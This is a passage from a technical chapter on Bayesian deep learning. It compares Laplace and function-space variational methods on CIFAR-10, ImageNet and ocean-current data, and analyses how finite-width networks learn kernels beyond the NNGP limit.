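The chapter compares most of these methods on residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows results for the smallest network, with about 272,000 parameters, and the largest, with about 856,000.

| Method | Test loss, smallest | Calibration error, smallest | Test loss, largest | Calibration error, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 0.282 | 0.039 | 0.252 | 0.037 |
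| Subset of 500 images | 0.555 | 0.299 | 0.403 | 0.221 |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace | 0.852 | 0.467 | 1.174 | 0.579 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.269 | 0.034 | 0.213 | 0.022 |
| ELLA, 20 features | 0.233 | 0.009 | 0.187 | 0.007 |
| Sampling, 64 samples | 0.231 | 0.006 | 0.185 | 0.015 |
| VaLLA, 100 inducing points | 0.228 | 0.007 | 0.183 | 0.009 |

ELLA, sampling and VaLLA gave similar results, and all three clearly improved on the trained network. The subset method again suffered because its prior variance was taken from the weight decay used in training and not tuned. None of these figures measures how far each method is from the full linearised process, which nobody could compute for networks and datasets of this size.

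On ImageNet, with over a million images and 1,000 classes, only ELLA and the fixed-mean process were practical for all the networks.

| Network | Measure | Trained network alone | ELLA | Fixed-mean process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million parameters | Test loss | 1.247 | 1.248 | 1.248 |
| 12 million parameters | Calibration error | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| 26 million parameters | Test loss | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.958 |
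| 26 million parameters | Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| 60 million parameters | Test loss | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.865 |
| 60 million parameters | Calibration error | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.024 |

The fixed-mean process roughly halved the calibration error but barely changed the test loss, and ELLA, with 20 features, had almost no effect on either. For the largest network, fitting the fixed-mean process took about 8 hours, compared with 19 for ELLA. Predicting with the fixed-mean process took twice as long as with the network alone, and predicting with ELLA took six times as long. This network is still far smaller than current large language models.

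## Can the posterior be fitted over functions directly?

We can fit an approximate posterior over functions directly, but the usual variational objective fails when the prior is a typical Gaussian process and the approximate posterior comes from a finite network. Each fix changes the prior, the objective or both.

People fit the posterior over functions directly because they often know more about the function than about the weights. For example, they may expect a yearly cycle, which the kernel exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′))), with x in years, expresses by giving function values exactly one year apart a correlation of 1. Nobody knows a simple distribution over the weights of a standard network that does the same. A finite ReLU network with one input is a straight line beyond its last kink, so unless it is constant, it can be periodic only over a limited range.

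Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, were also motivated by how much inference over weights can depend on network size. They fitted networks of several sizes to 20 points from y = x³. Mean-field inference over the weights gave drastically different predictions as the size changed, while inference over functions gave consistent predictions for the larger networks.

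### The objective over functions

The ELBO has the same form as before, except that Q and the prior P are now distributions over functions:

ELBO(Q) = E_Q[log p(y | f(X))] − KL(Q, P)

To draw a function from Q, we draw weights from an adjustable distribution and run the network. This makes the first term easy to estimate. The second is harder because functions have no ordinary density. Sun and colleagues proved that it is the largest divergence over finite sets of inputs or, if no set attains a largest value, the least upper bound:

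KL(Q, P) = sup over finite sets A of KL(Q_A, P_A)

Here Q_A and P_A are the joint distributions of the function values at the inputs in A. Adding an input to A never lowers the divergence, because extra information cannot make two distributions harder to tell apart.

Take the line f = θ₁x + θ₂ again, with standard normal parameters and the observation y = 1 at x = 1/3, with noise variance 1/9. If Q is the exact posterior, the divergences are:

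| Inputs in A | KL(Q_A, P_A) |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | 1.12 |
| Any two different inputs | 1.12 |

Two values determine the line, so sets of more than two inputs add nothing. The training input alone gives the maximum, because the observation does not change the prior distribution of the rest of the line given f(1/3).

Sun and colleagues tried searching for the set of inputs that gives the largest divergence, but the resulting networks generalised poorly. Such a search is likely to stay near the training data, so nothing makes the network follow the prior elsewhere. They therefore draw a new set at each step, made up of training inputs and random points from the region where they want predictions. They estimate the gradient of the divergence from sampled functions.

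Computing the divergence at a finite set of inputs can underestimate it, which weakens the prior's influence. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt, Ober and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect in linear regression, where the exact posterior is known. All the approximations overfitted to some extent. Drawing new inputs at each step came closest to the exact posterior, and estimating the gradient from samples tended to make the result worse. If the inputs stay fixed, the penalty on the mean acts only on combinations of weights that affect the function at those inputs.

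### Why the divergence can be infinite

Burt and colleagues also proved that the divergence is infinite whenever Q comes from a model with finitely many parameters and P is a non-degenerate Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is non-degenerate if there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs at which its covariance matrix is invertible.

The line has two parameters, so three inputs are enough to show this. As noted earlier, f(−1) − 2f(0) + f(1) is zero for every line. Under a Gaussian process with the squared exponential kernel, this combination is Gaussian with variance

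6 − 8 · 0.6065 + 2 · 0.1353 = 1.42

so the probability that it is exactly zero is zero. Q puts all its probability on functions to which P gives none, which makes the divergence infinite.

The argument also works for nonlinear networks. As two parameters vary, the three function values trace a surface in three-dimensional space. A surface has no volume, so a Gaussian with an invertible covariance matrix gives it zero probability. For a network with k parameters, the same argument needs only k + 1 suitable inputs. The proof requires the output at each input to be locally Lipschitz in the parameters, which holds for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks.

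The objective is therefore minus infinity for every Q and cannot be used to tell a good fit from a bad one. The divergence is infinite even when a finite network approximates a Gaussian process well. For example, finitely many random features can approximate the squared exponential kernel well, but the divergence is still infinite.

Rounding errors can hide the problem because the divergence grows slowly as the variance shrinks. If the combination above still had mean zero under Q but had variance 0.01 instead of zero, its divergence would be 2.0. With variance 10⁻⁶ it would be 6.6, and with 10⁻¹² it would be 13.5.

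Burt and colleagues proved that the divergence is also infinite between two ReLU networks with one hidden layer but different widths, if their parameters have densities. When the input is one-dimensional, a network with k hidden units has k kinks with probability one, so we can tell from the number of kinks which network a function came from.

### Taking the prior from the same network

If P and Q are pushforwards through the same network, the divergence between the distributions over functions is never larger than the divergence between the distributions over parameters. Suppose three parameter vectors have prior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two give the same function. If Q gives the three vectors probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the divergence over parameters is 0.10. Both distributions give the shared function probability 0.8, so the divergence over functions is zero.

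In general,

KL over parameters = KL over functions + average KL between parameters given the function

where the average is under Q. The last term is never negative, and it is zero if every function has only one parameter vector. A finite divergence between parameters therefore guarantees a finite divergence between functions. For the same Q, the ELBO over functions is at least as close to the log marginal likelihood.

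Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, use this result. Their prior is the pushforward of a Gaussian over the weights, and Q has a mean-field Gaussian over the weights of the same network. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw several sets of inputs, called context points.
2. Linearise the network at the mean of Q and, separately, at the mean of the prior. Both distributions of function values are then Gaussian.
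3. Compute the divergence at each set and keep the largest.
4. Subtract it from the expected log-likelihood, and update Q.

To save computation, they use only the last layer's covariance and replace the earlier layers' contribution with one random draw.

Only the penalty uses the linearised network, while the likelihood and the predictions use the original one. As shown earlier, the original network often predicts poorly when its weights are sampled from a Laplace Gaussian. Here, however, training discourages Q from spreading over weights that fit the data badly, because they lower the objective.

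The linearised penalty is most accurate when both Gaussians are narrow. It also depends on the prior mean. A prior centred on zero can have zero variance everywhere once linearised, as in the earlier example f = w₁w₂x.

Rudner and colleagues trained networks on Fashion-MNIST and tested whether they were more uncertain about handwritten digits than about clothing. The last column is the probability that a network is more uncertain about a randomly chosen digit than about a randomly chosen picture of clothing.

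| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Digits against clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.7% | 0.037 | 0.870 |
| Mean-field inference over weights | 91.0% | 0.038 | 0.931 |
| Deep ensemble | 92.5% | 0.019 | 0.892 |
| Over functions, context of single-colour images | 93.1% | 0.012 | 0.962 |
| Over functions, context of Japanese characters | 93.5% | 0.010 | 0.998 |

The Japanese characters gave the method information that the first three lacked. They resemble digits more than clothing, and the penalty encourages high uncertainty on them. On CIFAR-10, in a test against photographs of house numbers, single-colour images brought almost no gain over ordinary training (0.948 against 0.947). Images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, raised the score to 0.981, about the same as a deep ensemble's.

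### Adding the same noise to both distributions

A prior taken from the network is still a prior over weights, so it doesn't make smoothness or periodicity easier to specify. *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) keeps the Gaussian process prior and changes the divergence. It linearises the network, which makes Q a Gaussian process too. At M sampled inputs, it adds γM to the diagonal of both covariance matrices before computing the divergence between the two Gaussians. Every combination of function values then has positive variance under Q, and the divergence is finite.

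In the line example, M is 3, so the variance of f(−1) − 2f(0) + f(1) increases by 18γ under both distributions. The divergence for this combination is 9.7 with γ = 10⁻¹⁰, the value that Cinquin and Bamler use, but only 0.65 with γ = 0.01. A larger γ therefore weakens the prior, as they also found in their experiments.

Adding the same noise to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them, so the new objective may not be a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. Cinquin and Bamler justify this objective by generalised variational inference, which treats the divergence as a penalty that the user can choose.

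On 11 regression datasets, their method had the best average rank for test log-likelihood among six methods for Bayesian neural networks. It also came closer to the exact Gaussian process posterior than Sun and colleagues' method did.

### Finding a mode under a Gaussian process prior

Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, avoid the divergence altogether. They train one network under a Gaussian process prior and then apply a linearised Laplace approximation. Since functions have no density, they define a mode by comparing the probabilities of small neighbourhoods around different functions. Under technical conditions, a function that minimises

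−log p(y | f(X)) + ½‖f − m‖²

is a mode in this sense. Here m is the prior mean, and the norm measures how unusual a function is under the kernel. They apply the same objective to the functions that the network can represent, although they only conjecture that its minimisers are modes of the restricted posterior.

They estimate the squared norm at a finite set C of context points:

‖f − m‖² ≈ (f(C) − m(C))ᵀ K_C⁻¹ (f(C) − m(C))

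where K_C is the matrix of kernel values at those points. With the squared exponential kernel, a prior mean of zero and context points at 0 and 1, function values of 1 and 1 give 1.24, while values of 1 and −1 give 5.08. The penalty therefore favours smooth functions.

This estimate is never larger than the true squared norm, which may be infinite. Under the squared exponential kernel, every function with a finite norm is infinitely smooth, so a ReLU network with a kink has an infinite norm. A finite set of context points still gives a finite penalty, but the penalty grows without limit as the points fill the region around the kink. The theory assumes the network can represent some functions with a finite norm.

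After training, the Laplace step replaces the usual prior precision I/s² with

J_Cᵀ K_C⁻¹ J_C

where J_C stacks the Jacobians at the context points. For the line with context points at −1, 0 and 1, this gives the intercept a prior variance of 0.56 and the slope 0.43. The full Gaussian process has variance 1 at x = 0. The other 0.44 belongs to variation that no straight line can represent.

*Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (Lee, Koo and Kim, 2026) adds a similar penalty to ordinary variational inference over weights. The network gives the rate at which a ship's position, speed and course change, and the penalty favours functions that are smooth at a fixed set of points. The penalty is equivalent to multiplying the weight prior by another factor, so the method never compares a network with a whole Gaussian process. Lee, Koo and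 Kim report better accuracy and calibration on ship tracks from New York harbour.

### A test on ocean currents

Both papers by Cinquin and co-workers estimate currents in the Gulf of Mexico from the velocities of drifting buoys. The kernel and the networks both include known properties of fluid flow. The exact Gaussian process scores nearly the same in both papers, so the table combines their results.

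| Method | Prior | Test log-likelihood | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised Laplace | Over weights | −126,845 | 0.032 |
| Rudner and colleagues | Over weights | −22.7 | 0.034 |
| Sun and colleagues | Gaussian process | −35.3 | 0.018 |
| Cinquin and Bamler | Gaussian process | −6.6 | 0.021 |
| FSP-Laplace | Gaussian process | 0.28 | 0.017 |
| Exact Gaussian process | Gaussian process | −0.51 | 0.013 |

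The methods with a Gaussian process prior all had lower errors than those with a prior over weights. The exact Gaussian process had the lowest error, so using a network did not improve accuracy here. Ordinary linearised Laplace had only about twice the error of FSP-Laplace, so its extremely low log-likelihood must come mainly from error bars that were far too narrow.

### Implicit processes and non-Gaussian posteriors

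An implicit process is a random function that we can sample but whose density we cannot write down. Examples are a network with random weights and a simulator with random settings. The variational implicit process (VIP), which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2019, draws a fixed number of functions from the prior and represents the posterior by weighted sums of them. The coefficients are Gaussian, so the divergence is easy to compute. But for a fixed set of sampled functions, the approximate posterior is a Gaussian process even when the exact posterior is not. The flow-transformed implicit process (FTIP), from 2026, passes the coefficients through an invertible network, so the approximate posterior can be skewed or have several peaks.

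In both methods, every posterior sample is a combination of the same few functions. Ortega, Masegosa and Nielsen (2026), in *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes*, avoid this restriction with a method called GMVIP. It draws a new function g from the prior for every posterior sample and corrects it at a set Z of inducing points:

f(x) = g(x) + k_zᵀK_zz⁻¹(u − g(Z))

The vector u contains the new function values at the inducing points. The method estimates k_z and K_zz, the covariances defined in the previous section, from prior samples. Only the distribution of u changes during fitting, so the penalty is a divergence between two Gaussians over u. For a Gaussian process prior, the method is the standard inducing-point approximation. For other priors, the samples can retain non-Gaussian features of g at inputs away from the inducing points.

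The correction also changes the prior. When u has its prior mean and covariance, f has the same mean and kernel as g, but not necessarily the same distribution. Take g(x) = w₁w₂x with standard normal weights and one inducing point at x = 1. The formula becomes

f(x) = w₁w₂x + x(u − w₁w₂) = ux

This prior is exactly Gaussian, whereas the original prior has kurtosis 9. If we observe y = 1 at x = 1 with noise variance 1/9, the posterior for f(1) has mean 0.90 and variance 0.10, compared with 0.82 and 0.12 under the original prior.

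In one test, the prior was a predator-prey population simulator with random settings. The methods received noisy data up to time 15 and forecast the populations from time 20 to 30. The table shows averages over 20 simulated histories. VIP and FTIP each used 20 prior functions.

| Method | Root mean square error | Negative log-likelihood | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, without the data | 0.63 | 0.90 | 90% |
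| VIP | 0.50 | 11.32 | 72% |
| FTIP | 0.57 | 1.04 | 82% |
| GMVIP | 0.32 | 0.51 | 90% |

FTIP's more flexible posterior gave a much better log-likelihood than VIP's but a worse average forecast. GMVIP did best on both measures, even though its distribution over u was Gaussian. Using more prior functions improved the point forecasts of VIP and FTIP, but they were still worse than GMVIP's. GMVIP's samples did not follow the simulator's equations exactly, even before fitting.

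The advantage was smaller for forecasts of electricity use, with a prior made from similar days in earlier years. Fitting a Gaussian to the same historical curves and conditioning it on the data gave an error of 48.4, compared with 49.1 for GMVIP, but GMVIP had the better negative log-likelihood (4.35 compared with 6.63).

### Which posterior each method approximates

Changing the prior should change the predictions, even if inference is exact. In the first regression example, with y = 2 at x = 0 and noise variance 0.25, the squared exponential kernel gave a mean of 0.02 and a variance of 1.00 at x = 3. The random line with standard normal parameters gives a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 9.2 for the same observation, and both results are correct for their priors.

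| Method | Posterior it approximates |
|---|---|
| Rudner and colleagues | The network's own posterior over functions, if the weight prior is the same |
| Sun and colleagues | The posterior under the chosen process, compared only at sampled inputs |
| Cinquin and Bamler | The Gaussian process posterior, using a linearised network and a modified divergence |
| FSP-Laplace | The posterior under a Gaussian process restricted to a linearised network |
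| VIP and FTIP | The posterior under a prior made of weighted sums of sampled functions |
| GMVIP | The posterior under a substitute prior with the original mean and kernel |

Only Rudner and colleagues' method aims to reproduce the original Bayesian network's predictions. The tests of VIP, FTIP and GMVIP on standard regression datasets also adjusted the prior network's settings to the data, so the target itself changed during fitting.

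A better test score doesn't show that a method is closer to its intended posterior. Cinquin and colleagues modelled monthly carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, with a kernel designed for this dataset. The exact Gaussian process had a mean squared error of 35.7, and FSP-Laplace had 8.9. A perfect approximation to the Gaussian process posterior would have had the same error as the exact process, so the improvement must come from the network, which also received periodic features as inputs.

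## What does a fixed Gaussian process miss when a network learns features?

A fixed Gaussian process misses any effect of the targets on the kernel. The NNGP kernel for one hidden layer, σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(z) φ(z′)], depends on the two inputs, the activation function and the prior variances, but not on the targets. Two inputs therefore have the same correlation whether or not they belong to the same class. A deep kernel repeats this step at each layer, so it doesn't depend on the targets either.

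Feature learning is a change in a network's internal representations in response to data. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note that researchers dispute its definition but agree that, at a minimum, the hidden activations for a given input must change from their initial values. In the NNGP limit they do not change, so Helias and colleagues describe this limit as learning in the last layer only.

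In a finite network the kernel is random, and the data update its distribution. Pleiss and Cunningham (2021), in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, write the posterior mean as an average over kernels:

mean of f(x⋆) = E[k⋆ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y]

The expectation is over the posterior distribution of the kernel, which shrinks to a single fixed kernel as the network widens.

With a fixed kernel, the posterior mean is proportional to the targets. In a finite network, it can grow more than proportionally, as it did in the earlier ten-unit example, because a large target is evidence for a large kernel.

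### Finite models compared with their limits

Widening an ordinary network both fixes its kernel and lets it represent more functions, so comparing networks of different widths mixes the two effects. Pleiss and Cunningham separated them with deep Gaussian processes, in which each layer is itself a Gaussian process and can represent any continuous function at any width. Widening such a model adds no capacity, but they proved that it still turns the model into an ordinary Gaussian process.

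Their example is a two-layer model with squared exponential kernels. If the first layer has kernel k₁, the wide limit has kernel exp(k₁(x, x′) − 1), which depends only on the distance between the inputs. Fitting a noisy step function requires a kernel with long-range correlations on either side of the step and short-range correlations across it. A model of width 1 learned such a kernel and fitted the step, but the wide limit could not.

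They also compared models of different depths on six regression datasets, with at most 1,000 training examples each. All the models for a dataset had the same prior mean and covariance, so only the non-Gaussian part of the prior differed. The table shows test log-likelihoods, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Gaussian process | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | −0.532 | −0.520 | −0.482 |
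| Boston | −0.890 | −0.684 | −0.609 |
| Energy | −0.477 | −0.434 | −0.383 |
| Concrete | −0.663 | −0.573 | −0.620 |
| Power | −0.249 | −0.260 | −0.251 |
| PolTele | −0.476 | −0.381 | −0.318 |

The deep models did better on every dataset except Power. Pleiss and Cunningham also varied the width of Bayesian neural networks with one hidden layer. The best width was usually 8 to 16 units, and the scores of wider networks approached that of the limiting Gaussian process.

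Pleiss and Cunningham found a similar pattern in some conventionally trained networks with a fixed regulariser. Accuracy peaked at a width of about 1,000 on handwritten digits and at roughly 500 to 1,000 on CIFAR-10. But with very weak regularisation, extra width did little harm on the digits and often helped. They conclude that large width can hurt once a network has enough capacity, though they limit the claim to models with a reasonable Gaussian prior on the weights and the standard scaling.

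### Smaller outputs force the hidden layer to move

The standard limit divides the sum over hidden units by √m. Dividing by m instead keeps feature learning alive at infinite width. The example network becomes

f(x) = (1/m)(a₁w₁ + … + aₘwₘ)x

With standard normal weights, its slope starts close to zero when m is large. Suppose gradient flow must raise the slope to 1 to fit a single observation. The average product aⱼwⱼ then has to rise from 0 to 1, and solving the equations for gradient flow gives

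aⱼ → 1.10aⱼ + 0.46wⱼ and wⱼ → 1.10wⱼ + 0.46aⱼ

These coefficients do not depend on the width. The average of wⱼ², which is the hidden layer's kernel at x = 1, rises from 1 to 1.41. Under the standard scaling with 10,000 units, where each weight hardly moves, this kernel changes by only around 0.01% for the same change in slope.

Researchers call the standard regime "lazy" and the one with smaller outputs "rich". Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference at finite width by training a network of 200 ReLU units to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the output by a small number, the hidden weights grew and lined up with the three directions used by the smaller network. When they used a large multiplier, the loss still fell, but the hidden weights barely moved. Whether there is a sharp transition between the regimes depends on the model, according to *Deep Learning Theory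 through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026).

Simon and colleagues consider it widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features. This contradicts the general claim that width prevents feature learning, but not Pleiss and Cunningham, whose argument excludes scalings that permit feature learning at infinite width.

For Bayesian inference, changing the output scale alone is not enough. Dividing by m reduces the prior variance of the function to the order of 1/m, so with a fixed noise variance the posterior mean would shrink towards zero as the network widened. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) therefore also reduce the noise variance in proportion to 1/m in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*.

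### When the data grow with the width

The kernel can also change under the standard scaling if the number of observations n grows in proportion to the width m. This is the proportional limit. The simplest case is a linear network with one hidden layer and inputs with d coordinates:

f(x) = (1/√m)[a₁(w₁·x) + … + aₘ(wₘ·x)]/√d

For fixed output weights, f is linear in the remaining Gaussian weights. By the pushforward theorem it is then exactly a Gaussian process, with kernel

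Q(x·x′)/d, where Q = (a₁² + … + aₘ²)/m

The output weights affect the function's distribution only through the number Q. Let C be the matrix of values x·x′/d at the training inputs. Combining the prior density of Q with the likelihood of the targets gives, for large m and apart from a constant,

log p(Q | y) ≈ −(m/2)(Q − log Q) − ½ log det(QC + σ²I) − ½yᵀ(QC + σ²I)⁻¹y

The first term comes from the prior and peaks at Q = 1. If the dataset stays fixed while m grows, this term dominates and gives the NNGP kernel. If n grows with m, all three terms are of similar size, and Q settles at a value that depends on the targets.

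This value has a simple formula if there is no noise and the inputs are at right angles to each other, scaled so that C is the identity matrix. Let v be the average squared target and α = n/m. Setting the derivative of the log density to zero gives

Q² − (1 − α)Q − αv = 0

| n/m | Q if v = 4 | Q if v = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 0.27 |

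The kernel keeps its prior scale when there is little data per hidden unit, but as the amount of data per hidden unit grows, Q approaches v, the scale that maximises the marginal likelihood.

In a linear network with several hidden layers, each layer contributes a factor to Q. With n = m and the same assumptions, Q is v^(L/(L+1)) for L hidden layers. If v = 4, Q is 2 for one hidden layer, 2.83 for three and 3.48 for nine, so depth also moves the scale towards v. Helias and colleagues cite a proof of the corresponding result for infinite depth, where the posterior equals that of a shallow network whose prior maximises the marginal likelihood.

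Without noise, Q cancels from the posterior mean and only multiplies the variance, so a fixed Gaussian process would give the right mean but the wrong error bars. With noise, Q also affects the mean. Helias and colleagues warn that treating Q as exactly known ignores its remaining fluctuations, which matter for the predictive variance in some settings.

### The hidden layer learns more than a scale

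The hidden units' own kernel changes in a different way. If h(x) is the vector of hidden values at x, each target fixes the component of h(xᵢ) along the output weights, at yᵢ/√Q. The other m − 1 components keep their prior distribution. The average product of hidden values at inputs i and k is therefore

(1 − 1/m)Cᵢₖ + yᵢyₖ/(mQ)

The second term raises the similarity of inputs whose targets have the same sign and lowers it for inputs whose targets have opposite signs. Each change is tiny, but there are many of them and they add up. With n = m and v = 4, the eigenvalue of the hidden kernel along the vector of targets rises from 1 to about 3, while the other eigenvalues stay close to 1.

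The same posterior has two descriptions. Fixing the output weights gives a kernel that the data only rescale, while fixing the hidden weights gives one that contains the labels. The rescaled kernel is enough to predict the outputs, but it does not show what the hidden layer has learned.

### Testing the rescaled kernel

For nonlinear networks, no exact formula of this kind is known. Baglioni and colleagues approximate the random kernel by assuming that its fluctuations resemble those of a linear network. For a single output, this gives the NNGP kernel multiplied by one factor per hidden layer. The factors again balance the prior against the fit to the targets.

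They tested the approximation by sampling the posteriors of fully connected networks with 200 units per layer, using Langevin dynamics and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The data were two classes of handwritten digits, the cars and planes from CIFAR-10, and artificial Gaussian inputs. Their score is 1 if the theory accounts for all the difference between the sampled networks and the infinite-width prediction, and 0 if it does no better than that prediction.

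| Activation | Score for training loss | Score for test error |
|---|---|---|
| erf | 0.990 | 0.953 |
| ReLU | 0.978 | 0.970 |

The approximation became less accurate when both the depth and the amount of data per unit were large. On the Gaussian inputs, with 2.5 training examples per unit, errors grew once ReLU networks had more than three hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, with the same ratio but less noise and at least six layers, the samplers first settled near the predicted loss, sometimes for millions of steps. They then dropped to a lower training loss and, in some cases, a lower test error. The theory predicts neither change. The same pattern appeared with four sampling algorithms, and the drop became larger when Baglioni and colleagues enlarged the network and the dataset together. The rescaled kernel therefore describes only a temporary phase of sampling in these networks.

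They also tested the smaller output scale on ReLU networks with four hidden layers, using 1,000 images of cars and planes. The last hidden layer's kernel had clear blocks for the two classes. The rescaled NNGP kernel has no such blocks but still predicted the test error well. This resembles the two descriptions of the linear network.

The smaller output scale substantially reduced the test error, almost entirely by reducing the variance of the predictions. The test error includes this variance because it is the average squared error of individual posterior samples. Averaging the samples before measuring the error would show much less improvement.

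In convolutional networks, the data can reshape the kernel as well as rescale it. The kernel is a sum of contributions from pairs of image positions, and the data change the weight of each pair. This changes the mean prediction for individual images even without noise. Baglioni and colleagues compared the predicted changes with those in sampled networks trained on 500 Fashion-MNIST images. The theory reproduced much of the variation between images for separating pullovers from coats. With all ten classes, it overestimated many of the changes in the mean logits.

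These experiments also show that a narrower network is not always better. A kernel that adapts to 500 training images can also overfit them. For pullovers and coats, reducing the number of channels lowered the training loss but raised the test error. With all ten classes, test accuracy was highest at an intermediate width.

### Posteriors on functions that are rare under the prior

Large-deviation theory describes events whose probability falls exponentially as a system grows. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, apply it to networks whose output is divided by an extra √m and whose noise variance is divided by m. This is equivalent to keeping the standard network and noise but multiplying the targets by √m, so as m grows, fitting the data requires functions that are increasingly rare under the Gaussian process prior.

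The probability that the scaled output is close to h is roughly exp(−mI(h)), where I is called the rate function. In the linear example at x = 1,

I(h) = the minimum over Q of h²/(2Q) + (Q − 1 − log Q)/2

The first term measures how improbable the output is under the kernel Q, and the second measures how improbable the kernel is. Holding Q at 1 gives the Gaussian process's rate, which is 0.5 for h = 1. Allowing Q to rise to 1.62 lowers the rate to 0.377, because the first term falls by more than the second rises. With 100 hidden units, the network is roughly 200,000 times more likely to produce this output than the Gaussian process, ignoring factors that do not grow exponentially with width.

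Papagiannouli and colleagues prove that conditioning on data adds the squared error to this cost. As the network widens, the posterior concentrates on the functions h that, together with a kernel κ, minimise

½[(h(x₁) − y₁)² + … + (h(xₙ) − yₙ)²] + ½‖h‖²_κ + I(κ)

The norm measures how unusual h is under κ, and I(κ) measures how unusual κ is under the prior. The best κ provably differs from the NNGP kernel whenever the targets are not all zero. In the linear example, with y = 1 and a noise variance of 0.25/m, the minimum is at Q = 1.49 and h = 0.86. The Gaussian process with the same noise predicts 0.80.

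They checked the theory on networks with one hidden layer. For the prior, they drew ten million networks at each of four widths from 32 to 256, and the measured rates for extreme outputs approached the predicted curve as the width grew. For the posterior, they sampled ReLU networks with 128 hidden units trained on six points from a step function and predicted the value at a distant input.

| Scaling | Mean | Standard deviation |
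|---|---|---|
| Smaller output, sharper likelihood | 1.936 | 0.187 |
| Standard | 1.879 | 1.977 |

The first distribution was centred close to the theory's prediction. But these numbers are only weak evidence that the data changed the kernel, and the prior experiment is the stronger test. Even with a fixed kernel, the change of scale would divide the standard deviation by √128, to about 0.175, and the two means differ by only 0.057.

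The scaling also limits what we can learn from the theory about uncertainty. The theory assumes that observations become more precise as the network gets wider, whereas the noise in a real dataset is fixed. In the infinite-width limit, the error bars shrink to zero.

### What remains Gaussian

The table assumes regression with Gaussian noise and describes the distribution of a function value.

| Regime | Kernel | Predictive distribution |
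|---|---|---|
| Infinite width, fixed data | Fixed by the prior | Exactly Gaussian |
| Finite width, fixed data | Random, and updated by the data | Gaussian only for a given kernel |
| Data and width growing together | Rescaled or reshaped by the targets | Gaussian for the learned kernel, approximately so in nonlinear networks |
| Smaller output and sharper likelihood | Selected together with the function | Concentrates on one function or a mixture of several |

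The mixture in the last row can arise because the equations for the kernels may have several solutions. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes the general infinite-width limit in this regime as a mixture of these solutions. Under the prior, a hidden unit's pre-activations are Gaussian given the previous layer's kernel. Conditioning on the data reweights this distribution, so the hidden units are generally no longer Gaussian.

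For classification, Baglioni and colleagues need a Laplace approximation for the logits as well as their approximation of the kernel.

### Linearising after training

The linearised Laplace approximation also gives a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, but it fixes the kernel after training. Take a network with two inputs and one linear hidden unit, f(x) = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and suppose training ends at a = 1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The derivatives with respect to a, w₁ and w₂ are x₁, x₁ and x₂, so with prior variance 1 the kernel is

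2x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′

Before training, the prior treated both inputs alike. The new kernel gives twice as much variance to the slope along x₁, the input the network learned to use. The kernel of the standard infinite-width limit could not contain this learned feature.

However, the approximation treats this feature as certain. If training had ended at w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.6, the kernel would favour that direction instead. The exact posterior averages over all such directions, weighting each by how well it fits the data and the prior, whereas the linearised process uses only one. Its error bars include the effect of small changes in w₁ and w₂, but its kernel stays the same however uncertain the direction is.

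A fixed Gaussian process misses less if training barely changes the network's features. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a language model is nearly linear in its parameters during fine-tuning. A kernel computed at the pretrained weights would then already contain the features learned in pretraining and would change little during fine-tuning.
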